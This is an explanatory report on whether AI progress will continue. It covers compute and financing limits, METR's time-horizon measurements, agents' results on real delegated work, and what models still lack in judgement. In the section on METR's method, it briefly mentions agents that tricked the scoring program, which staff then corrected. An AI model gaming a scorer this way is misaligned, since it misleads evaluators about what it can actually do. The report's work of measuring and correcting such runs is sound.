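C is the computing power used for training, E is the computing power used for experiments, A is algorithmic efficiency, and F is a function estimated from data. λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. A can grow at a steady rate only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, so algorithmic efficiency settles at a growth rate λ/β times that of experimental compute. A company that slows its purchases of computing power therefore slows both the training of its models and the search for better methods.

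They estimate that the time horizon grows as effective compute raised to the power 0.454. If training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve 3.5-fold, effective compute grows 14-fold. The time horizon then grows 14^0.454 = 3.3-fold a year and doubles about every seven months. This matches the record from 2019 to 2025, but they chose the figure of 3.5 to fit that record, so the match is not a test. If computing power only doubled each year, its logarithmic growth rate would be half as high, algorithms would improve 1.9-fold a year, and the time horizon would take about fourteen months to double.

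For a forecast they took OpenAI's own projections of its spending up to 2030, in which growth slows from about 2028, and assumed that the final rate continues. They compared the result with a simple extension of the past trend:

| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |
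| One-week tasks, 50% success, with diminishing returns | 7 years |

Harder milestones are delayed more because AI reaches the easier ones while computing power is still growing fast. The last row comes from a version of the model in which each extra unit of computing power helps less than the one before. Whitfill and colleagues checked their model on two families of AI models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members differ in size but share the same methods. The straight-line relationship they expected fitted well but levelled off slightly for the largest models, which gave them some reason to try the version with diminishing returns.

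The model's most contestable assumption is that experiments, not researchers, limit the search for better algorithms. This rules out the possibility that automated researchers will speed up AI research without more chips. Adding human researchers to the model changes the result only a little. Halving the growth of computing power then cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. A large and fast-growing supply of automated researchers could change the result much more.

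Spending on computing has not yet slowed. In November 2026 Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that OpenAI's spending was tripling each year and Anthropic's was quadrupling. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### Limits on time, power and chips

Developers have been training their models for longer, by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020, but this source of growth will probably run out soon. Epoch AI argues that a training run of more than about nine months makes no economic sense, because a company that started later could use better chips and methods. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Once training runs stop getting longer, growth of fivefold a year would fall to about 3.6-fold, unless companies use more chips at once to make up for it.

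That requires more and larger data centres. A gigawatt-scale site, which draws as much electricity as roughly a million American homes, takes about two years to build. Electricity supply has not stopped the growth so far. The record for power capacity at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Computing capacity at the largest site has grown faster, doubling every seven months, because newer chips do more with the same power. The largest site now, Colossus 2, has the computing capacity of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028. If no larger site opens before then, the doubling time will have lengthened to about eleven months.

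Chip factories are a tighter constraint. The total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI found that the supply of fast memory and advanced packaging, not of processors, limited output in 2025. Packaging is the step that joins memory and processor into one unit.

Leading AI companies have grown faster than the supply of chips by taking a larger share of it. At the end of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15% to 20% of the world's working AI chips, measured by computing power. In an example from Epoch AI, they start at 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. After that, they can grow only as fast as the industry, which would have to more than double its investment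 every year for them to keep quadrupling. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, about a quarter of what the American economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI concludes that this could happen only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

### Whether the money will last

A gigawatt of computing capacity can cost as much as $50 billion, according to an estimate by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, reported by The Information. The largest technology companies used to pay for this capacity out of their earnings. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow or draw on savings.

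Lenders were still willing to finance AI computing power in the summer. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) identifies nearly $50 billion of debt funding a construction programme that Anthropic announced when its annual revenue was running below $9 billion. Of this debt, $34.5 billion pays for chips that Anthropic leases. Broadcom, which supplies the chips, promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of it if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders charged 5.75% on most of the guaranteed portion and 8.5% on the part without a guarantee. Epoch AI infers that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on computing power. The Information called capital the main bottleneck in an article about a panel of executives from smaller cloud companies. Both may be right, because suppliers have less reason to guarantee a small customer's debts. The guarantees also mean that Broadcom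 would lose money if Anthropic missed its payments.

AI shares then fell, and on 5 November 2026 the Nasdaq Composite, an index dominated by technology companies, dropped 5.5%, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026). Investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction, according to Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026). An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, 24/7 Wall St. reported in *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026).

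Two weeks after the worst day of the fall in share prices, Anthropic still raised about $81 billion in the largest sale of shares to the public on record, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Share prices affect computing power slowly because builders have already started on the large data centres that will open in 2027. If investors did cut back this autumn, growth in computing power would slow mainly from late 2028.

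## How long a task AI systems can finish without help

More computing power supports the forecast only if it lets AI systems do more with less human help. METR, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California, has measured this since March 2025 using the time horizon. This is the length of task an agent can finish at a given success rate, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The time horizon of the best models rose from about two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026. But when OpenAI's staff gave agents real research jobs that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished fewer than half of them without help.

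### How METR measures it

METR uses self-contained tasks, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result. The method, set out in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, has four steps:

1. METR hires skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, and times them on the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task (the square root of 1 × 4).
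2. METR connects a model to software that lets it run commands and use tools, and this agent attempts every task six times. Staff look for runs in which the agent tricked the scoring program, and correct those scores.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% time horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

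The curve is logistic, which means that it falls in an S shape from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Its equation is:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is how long the task takes a human. The parameter α is higher for more capable agents, and β measures how quickly an agent's chances fall as tasks get longer. The odds of success are p ÷ (1 − p), which is 1 to 1 at 50% and 4 to 1 at 80%. Because the equation uses the logarithm of t, each doubling of length cuts the odds by the same factor, whether from one minute to two or from one day to two. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted the curve to each agent separately, so an old model's score does not change when a new one arrives.

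### The gap between 50% and 80%

Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of eight hours, and each doubling of length halves its odds. On four-hour tasks its odds are 2 to 1. On two-hour tasks they are 4 to 1, so its 80% horizon is two hours. Higher success rates require much shorter tasks:

| Success rate | Odds | Length of task |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 8 hours |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 2 hours |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 53 minutes |
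| 98% | 49 to 1 | 10 minutes |

The success rate an agent needs depends on the consequences of failure. A programmer who can test code and discard bad attempts may accept an agent that succeeds half the time. Thomas Kwa, one of the method's main developers, wrote in a January 2026 note for METR that some work is worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more, because it has to be reliable and is hard to check. The agent in the example reaches that rate on ten-minute tasks.

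METR does not publish horizons for success rates as high as 99%. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would need about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty. Even the 80% horizon depends partly on results from much harder tasks, because the equation has only two adjustable numbers and one curve has to fit both the easy tasks and the hard ones. If a new agent starts to solve a few very long tasks, the curve gets flatter, and the agent's 80% horizon can fall even though it has become no worse at any task. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that the published 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer, though the correction could be anywhere from zero to 50%.

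Letting an AI system retry a task helps less than its average success rate suggests. Six independent attempts with a 50% chance each would produce at least one success 98% of the time. But when METR ran OpenAI's GPT-5 on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, the agent always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, found the same pattern across many models. Their paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reports that all the runs in a set of repeated runs had the same result in 83% of sets, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent.

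### What a time horizon does not measure

An eight-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of the task, not to how long an agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent might finish a task that takes a person eight hours in one hour. An agent might also run for three days and produce nothing useful. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than one long task, because a thousand people could divide them up.

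Nor does an eight-hour horizon mean that AI can do a day of anyone's job. METR gives three reasons:

- The people it times are new to the task, like a freelancer or a recent hire. An employee who already knows the project could do the same work faster, so a task that METR counts as eight hours may be much less than a day's work for that employee.
- The tasks come from a few technical fields, and METR expects horizons to differ greatly in others.
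- Most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests.

Horizons vary widely between fields. Using the same method in other fields, METR found similar horizons for mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks in which an agent uses a computer by looking at the screen. Kwa put the horizon of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found that the time people needed was a poor predictor of whether AI would succeed across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

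A time horizon also measures only ability, and a company that uses an agent with a week-long horizon may still require a person to approve every step. Kwa warned against assuming that doubling the horizon doubles the automation. If an agent needs help half as often, each remaining failure will probably be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

### From two seconds to a working week

The record starts with GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI with a horizon of about two seconds, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The latest results come from an update that METR published on 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, as Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish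 a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information. These are the estimates for some of the models in between:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | About 2 seconds |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | 2024 | 39 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
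| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week |

METR revised its tasks over time, so the rows are only roughly comparable. If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon has grown about 72,000-fold since GPT-2, or just over 16 doublings in less than eight years.

Growth has also sped up. METR's first paper found that the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. The estimate in the November update is about 3.6 months. The horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and tenfold if it doubles every 3.6 months.

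Effective compute alone can't easily explain the faster rate. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, a tenfold yearly rise in the horizon would need effective compute to grow about 160-fold a year, and nobody estimates that it has. One likely reason for the faster rate is that developers have learned to train models by reinforcement on problems that a computer can mark, and METR uses the same kind of task. Kwa pointed out that anything a program can score can be used for training. If this training is the main cause, the recent acceleration is good evidence about work that a computer can check and much weaker evidence about other work. In its November update, METR also tested models on some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did worse on them.

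### How far to trust the numbers

Any single horizon estimate is very uncertain. Kwa gave a 95% confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, and said he had no idea whether the true figure was three and a half hours or six and a half. The uncertainty comes mostly from a shortage of long tasks. In *How to game the METR plot*, a December 2025 LessWrong post, the pseudonymous writer shash42 complained that nearly all of that year's progress fell between one and four hours, a range in which METR then had only 14 tasks. A developer who happened to train on similar problems could have raised its model's measured horizon considerably.

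METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. By May the best models were succeeding on so many of the tasks that METR added a warning to its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The November set has much longer tasks, but these are harder to time because someone has to pay several experts to spend a week or more on each.

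The estimated growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for errors in the human timings. METR normally ignores attempts in which the person failed. Counting them raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, since a task that an expert fails after six hours probably takes longer than six hours. A consistent bias as large as the difference between one expert and another could raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all the models equally shifts the whole trend line up or down without changing its slope.

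If METR gave its harder tasks to stronger experts, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and recent progress would look slower. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR. Kwa said his colleague Tom Cunningham had a related worry, that consistently misjudging the length of the long, untimed tasks would distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned METR's assumption that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Using the results of 26 AI models on 228 tasks, they estimated how hard each task was for the models, then fitted a flexible curve relating that difficulty to human time. Over most of the range, the curve was close to the straight line METR assumes. Between about 2 and 30 minutes it was nearly flat, so a 20-minute task was hardly more difficult for AI than a 3-minute one. Going from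 a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on tasks not used in the fitting better than the straight line did, on all 12 scores they used. The correction mainly affects models from the GPT-4 period, whose horizons lay between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the two methods give nearly the same horizons, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. They also found that METR's published horizons match a plain score of general ability on these tasks almost perfectly, so the chart ranks the models well even where its times are inaccurate.

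Their result matters more for the future, because the tasks they analysed run to about 30 hours at most and nobody knows how difficulty rises beyond that. If week-long tasks are barely harder for AI than two-day tasks, the length of task it can finish will jump even if AI itself improves little. Progress will seem to stall if difficulty rises steeply instead.

### A forecast that lasted seven weeks

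Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made a forecast in 2020 that put transformative AI later than most current estimates do, and she has since underestimated progress again. On 14 January 2026 she predicted how long the longest 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would be at the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, and she raised her median to 24 because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of less than about 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than about 40.

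Claude Opus 4.6 appeared in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours. This was still below the forecast Cotra had made, but ten months of the year remained, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) no longer found it plausible that agents would struggle with 24-hour tasks in December. The 95% range ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, so she did not take the 12-hour estimate literally. She was more impressed by the results on individual tasks. METR's set had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take a person over eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. She now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could still measure it.

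A working week is about 40 hours, so the November result for GPT-6 Astra is at the top of her January range and less than half of her March guess. METR has changed its tasks since then and companies have released newer models, so the comparison is rough. Still, it suggests that her first forecast was too low and her second may prove too high.

Cotra also doubted that time horizons will mean much beyond a few weeks. A one-hour job, such as finding the cause of a failed test, is almost impossible to split between several people, because each step depends on the one before. A month-long project is easier to split, and a year-long one is usually many shorter tasks. If all long projects could be split this way, agents that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could take on projects of any size, with some managing the others.

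She thinks this probably won't work fully, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly that people with no view of the whole could carry it out might itself take two months. But agents are cheap and patient, and can write far more documentation than people would put up with, so she thinks it might still work surprisingly well for many software projects, though she was unsure how far it would go. METR's original tasks do not test this kind of work, since they are all self-contained, as Kwa noted, while most projects that last months require people to work together. It is unclear whether a "three-year horizon" would mean working for three years with a manager's feedback or with none.

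### What happens on real work

OpenAI's staff delegate research and programming work to AI agents. In November 2026, the company reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) that agents finished without help 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. That average covers very different kinds of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents succeeded on 79% of jobs that involved checking on a model's training, but failed on 75% of complex programming for inference, which means running a trained model to produce answers.

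In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) defined this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A system could meet this definition and still fail half of the shorter jobs, because the definition covers only well-defined tasks and gives no success rate. Under the definition, people also still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

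A success rate on delegated work depends on which tasks people delegate. If researchers hand over only the jobs they expect an agent to manage, 46% overstates the agents' ability. If they hand over harder jobs as the agents improve, the rise from 23% understates the progress, and OpenAI did report in September that its agents were taking on increasingly complex tasks. An unreliable agent can still be worth its cost. Udinmwen reports that some researchers spend $23,000 a day on computing for their agents.

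Google DeepMind published figures in October on changes to its computer code. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026). This test is stricter than OpenAI's in one way, since a single useful hint from an engineer counts as help. It is also harder to interpret as a measure of ability, because an engineer may step in when the agent is stuck or when she has thought of something better to build.

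Epoch AI tried the models on its own staff's work. In October it gave six models 11 tasks, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles, as Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. The tasks required the models to gather background and use several tools, and Epoch AI graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*. A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two best models on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. None of the six models in that round met the employee standard, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

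The 65% score is the share of grading points the models earned, not the share of the work they can do. A person would still have to edit an article that met two-thirds of an editor's requirements. Eleven tasks from one institute are also a small sample. The test is useful mainly because workers have to find background information and a person has to judge the results, neither of which is true of METR's original tasks.

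Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmarks make AI look better than this. Benchmark designers often choose tasks to show progress over older models, and these tasks may not show how a model compares with a person. Designers also favour tasks that are easy to grade. Developers sometimes train their models to do well on a particular benchmark.

### Does the benchmark overstate ability thirtyfold?

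In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), technology writer Ramez Naam tried to measure the gap. METR had not published horizons for all the models in question, so he estimated each model's horizon on METR's tasks from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. He then compared these estimates with horizons based on OpenAI's and Google's own records.

At 80% success, the converted horizon was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. The gap was larger for the scenario *AI 2027*, whose horizons were more than 110 times as long as those inside either company. Using a 26.7-hour estimate for the best models available on 1 September, Naam got ratios of 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. Dividing 26.7 hours by those ratios gives an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

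OpenAI accepts that its models do less well on jobs from its employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). People disagree about how to interpret the difference. Naam answered three objections in an addendum: that the index might be the wrong measure, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other two companies, and that some of the tasks might be impossible.

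The objection about the index has some merit for the largest ratios. METR directly measured GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon at about 40 hours. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally go with a 50% horizon of 100 hours or more, so the 26.7-hour estimate looks too high unless another model was well ahead of GPT-6 Astra. The 33-fold ratio fits METR's measurement better. Multiplying 12 minutes by 33 gives an 80% horizon of 6.6 hours, about a sixth of METR's 50% horizon, which is a plausible gap.

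Anthropic has published less about its internal work than OpenAI has, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in a recent study of the company. But the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 65% on Epoch AI's test, which suggests that Anthropic's released models do not have a large lead. Anthropic could still be ahead in unreleased models or better at organising its agents.

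The objection about impossible tasks is the most serious. METR checks its tasks before using them, while an employee may ask an agent to fix a fault that does not exist or to make an unworkable idea work. The agent in the earlier example has a 50% horizon of eight hours and an 80% horizon of two. If 15% of real tasks are impossible at every length, it must succeed on 94% of the others (odds of 16 to 1) to reach 80% overall. It can do that only on tasks of half an hour or less, so its 80% horizon falls from two hours to 30 minutes, although its ability has not changed. Its 50% horizon falls much less, from 8 hours to 5.6. If 20% of tasks are impossible, no agent can beat 80%.

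A comparison at 50% is therefore fairer, and it shows a smaller but still large gap. OpenAI's agents finished 46% of tasks in the two-to-four-hour range, so their 50% horizon on real work is probably a little under three hours. METR's figure of about 40 hours for GPT-6 Astra is roughly 15 times as long. Part of that gap may come from how each group counts hours. If OpenAI counts the time of an employee who knows the project, a three-hour job might take one of METR's newcomers most of a day.

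The forecast depends less on the size of the gap than on whether it is growing. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons on real work also doubled every 3.6 months, agents would reach today's benchmark results on real work in about 18 months. Naam argues that they will take much longer, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. But this evidence covers four months at one company and uses the success rate that impossible tasks distort most. Over a slightly longer period, the share of two-to-four-hour jobs that OpenAI's agents finished alone doubled.

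## What AI systems still lack when answers cannot be checked quickly

So far, the evidence is mixed on the forecast's third claim, that more capable machines will develop autonomous judgement. The best models almost always answer simple written questions correctly, and they are getting better at rating arguments. But they don't learn from the jobs they do, and they are still poor at deciding which research is worth doing.

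Five steps separate a tool from a machine with autonomous judgement:

| Step | What would count as taking it | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steady reliability | Getting an easy task right every time, however someone words it | Nearly there for short written questions, less so for pictures |
| Use of unstated context | Doing what the person meant, including what nobody wrote down | Uneven, with mistakes on hard tasks |
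| Learning on the job | Making fewer mistakes after six months than a fresh copy of the same system would | Not yet |
| Judging quality without a score | Agreeing with experts as often as experts agree with one another | Improving for written arguments, close to guessing for research proposals |
| Choosing what is worth doing | Picking work that experts find useful, with no list to pick from | Borderline at best |

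The steps are ordered by how much a person can leave to the system. AI may reach a later step before an earlier one, because a model that rates arguments well may still miscount the mugs in a photograph.

### Getting simple things right every time

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliably AI models answer questions that most people can answer in about a minute. Examples include counting the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them, and naming the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The researchers, who work at Google, kept a question only if at least one of five leading models got it wrong at least once in four attempts. They then wrote variants that changed the names, wording or layout but needed the same reasoning. Four people tried each original question without a calculator or search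 engine, and the researchers dropped it if fewer than three answered correctly. After further checks, 544 questions remained, in 136 families of four.

Eighteen models attempted every question six times. The usual score is the share of attempts that are right. Kelly and colleagues added a stricter one, the chance that a model gets all four questions in a family right four times each, which makes sixteen correct answers out of sixteen. If a model answers one question correctly c times out of six, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six are all correct is:

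C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. One wrong answer in six cuts a question's score from 100% to 5 ÷ 15, or 33%. The family's score is the product of its four question scores.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right but averaged only 86% on the stricter score. These are the results for some of the 18:

| Model | One attempt right | All sixteen right |
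|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were random, a success rate of 97.8% would produce sixteen correct answers in a row only 70% of the time. It did much better than that because nearly all its failures were on the same few questions. On average, its chance of solving a question at least once in four attempts was 97.9%, and its chance of solving it all four times was 97.5%. A company can plan around these failures once it has found them. Most models were less predictable. Across all 18, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right, and the rest from questions it got right only sometimes.

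People also make mistakes on these questions, answering 90.8% of the original ones correctly, a lower rate than the best twelve models achieved on the full set. Each person tried a question only once, so the experiment did not measure how consistent people are. If everyone had a 9.2% chance of error on every attempt, a person would get sixteen attempts in a row right only 21% of the time. If the same people always missed the same questions, the figure would be 91%. In either case, people would probably do no better than GPT-6.2 Astra. The comparison slightly favours people, because the researchers had removed the questions that people found hard and kept those that models got wrong.

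Models still struggle mostly with vision, which accounts for 73% of the wrong answers. They misjudge positions and directions, miscount objects, and have trouble when one object partly hides another. Reasoning for longer does little to fix this. When Kelly and colleagues raised Gemini 4 Carbon from low to high reasoning effort, its strict score rose from 55% to 98% on mathematical and symbolic questions but only from 67% to 70% on vision.

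The test covers single questions, but an agent may take hundreds of steps to finish a job. An agent that gets each step right 99.9% of the time, and never catches its mistakes, has a 61% chance of completing 500 steps without an error. On long jobs, an agent therefore needs to catch mistakes as well as avoid them.

### Doing what people meant

Eight percent of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam had a different cause. The model answered a more familiar question than the one it was asked. For example, when a well-known riddle had its key detail changed, the model gave the answer to the original. The question contained the necessary information, but the model relied on what such questions usually mean.

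A similar weakness appears in much harder work. In June, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its most difficult software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread nuanced instructions. An agent has only the text of the request and any files it can open, without the shared experience that often helps a person notice they have misunderstood a colleague.

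Automatic tests often miss this problem because they cover only what somebody thought to write down. Code can pass every test and still be unwelcome to the team that has to maintain it. In 2025 METR measured a time horizon of about one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but AI tools slowed down the software developers in its trial, even though many of their tasks took about an hour. According to METR's *Research Update* (2025), this may be partly because AI is better at work a program can score than at the work people give it.

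When Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, the models had to find background information themselves, and none met the employee standard in the latest round. An agent can fill in some missing context by asking questions, but it first has to notice that something is missing. Results on the altered riddles suggest that models sometimes don't.

### Learning from the job

A bank could test whether its lending program learns from experience. After six months of use, the bank would give the same new applications to the program, with any notes it had kept, and to a fresh copy without notes. If the experienced program made clearly better decisions, it would have learned something from those six months.

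Today's models would learn on the job only what their notes contain, though developers release better versions every few months. The strict score on Humanity's First Exam rose from 83% with GPT-6 Astra to 92% with GPT-6.2 Astra. Frequent new versions can replace on-the-job learning for general skills, such as reading a chart, but they help less with knowledge that matters only to one employer, such as the fact that a particular baker always pays late in August but in full.

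This step affects the two after it. People learn which projects are worth starting partly by seeing their own fail. A model can read about thousands of failures, but it is unclear how well that substitutes for experience.

### Judging quality without a score

Researchers can test a model's judgement on questions without agreed answers by comparing its opinions with those of experts. Redwood Research, a non-profit organisation, created Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), a set of more than a thousand arguments about philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and the model score each argument, and researchers compare the scores. METR (2026) used LMCA in September to test Claude Opus 5.5.

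METR also had models score philosophical arguments for its November report, and the models did worse than people, according to Newsroom America. But they are catching up. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, extends the trend in LMCA scores since 2023 and expects models to match human experts in the first half of 2028. He also reports that models have improved at writing human-graded comments on research notes about AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend).

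Models did much worse at judging research proposals. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models chose between two proposals for AI safety research in each of 92 pairs. The best model made the same choice as experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with three newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026). Two scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below 50%.

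With only 92 pairs, random guessing would usually score between 40% and 60%. The best model's 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing, especially as it was the highest of several scores. Likewise, a score somewhat below 50% does not show that GPT-6.2 Astra judges worse than chance. But the sample is large enough to rule out a big improvement, because a model whose true rate of agreement with experts was 70% would score 50% or less in fewer than one in ten thousand runs.

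Surprisingly, models improve steadily at rating arguments about AI safety but not at choosing between proposals for AI safety research. One likely reason is that a careful reader can find most of the flaws in an argument, while the value of a proposal depends more on things outside the text, such as whether the experiment will work, whether someone has already tried it, and whether anyone will use the result. Experts know some of this from experience.

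Both tests treat the experts' opinion as correct, so a model with better judgement than the experts would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. The tests can show whether a model matches expert judgement, but they would be poor at detecting one that surpasses it.

### Choosing what is worth doing

Picking the better of two proposals is easier than thinking of a good one. In their November tests, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is a fair test of the last step because these researchers design evaluations professionally and know which ones they would want to run.

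Newsroom America, summarizing an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR's employees considered none of the designs useful. It also reports that METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Both statements can be true if the bar was competence, since a competent design may still not measure anything METR needs to know.

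The rise from one grade to the next matters because counting only useful designs can hide progress. Suppose a design is useful only if it meets ten separate requirements. A model that meets each requirement half the time produces a useful design about once in a thousand attempts. If it meets each requirement 80% of the time, about 11% of its designs are useful, and at 95%, about 60% are. A researcher who counted only useful designs would see almost none for a long time, then what seemed to be a sudden leap.

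On an open-ended research task, METR saw a related weakness in Claude Mythos 5, which made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. Choosing the wrong measure can waste a whole project even if every later step is done well. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, which is consistent with this weakness but could also reflect a decision about how much to let the agents do.

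Todd cites a more encouraging result from a benchmark of "research taste". A model designs experiments to learn, for example, how best to adapt another model to a task, and it scores higher if it gets the same performance with less computing power. Progress on this benchmark sped up around the start of 2026. However, because the benchmark supplies the goal and a computer measures the result, it tests whether a model can find an efficient way to answer a question, which is a large part of research, but not whether the model can choose a question worth asking.

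Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, welcomed METR's more creative tests and said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish, because every result takes hours of expert time and experts disagree.

### Where AI already does better than experts

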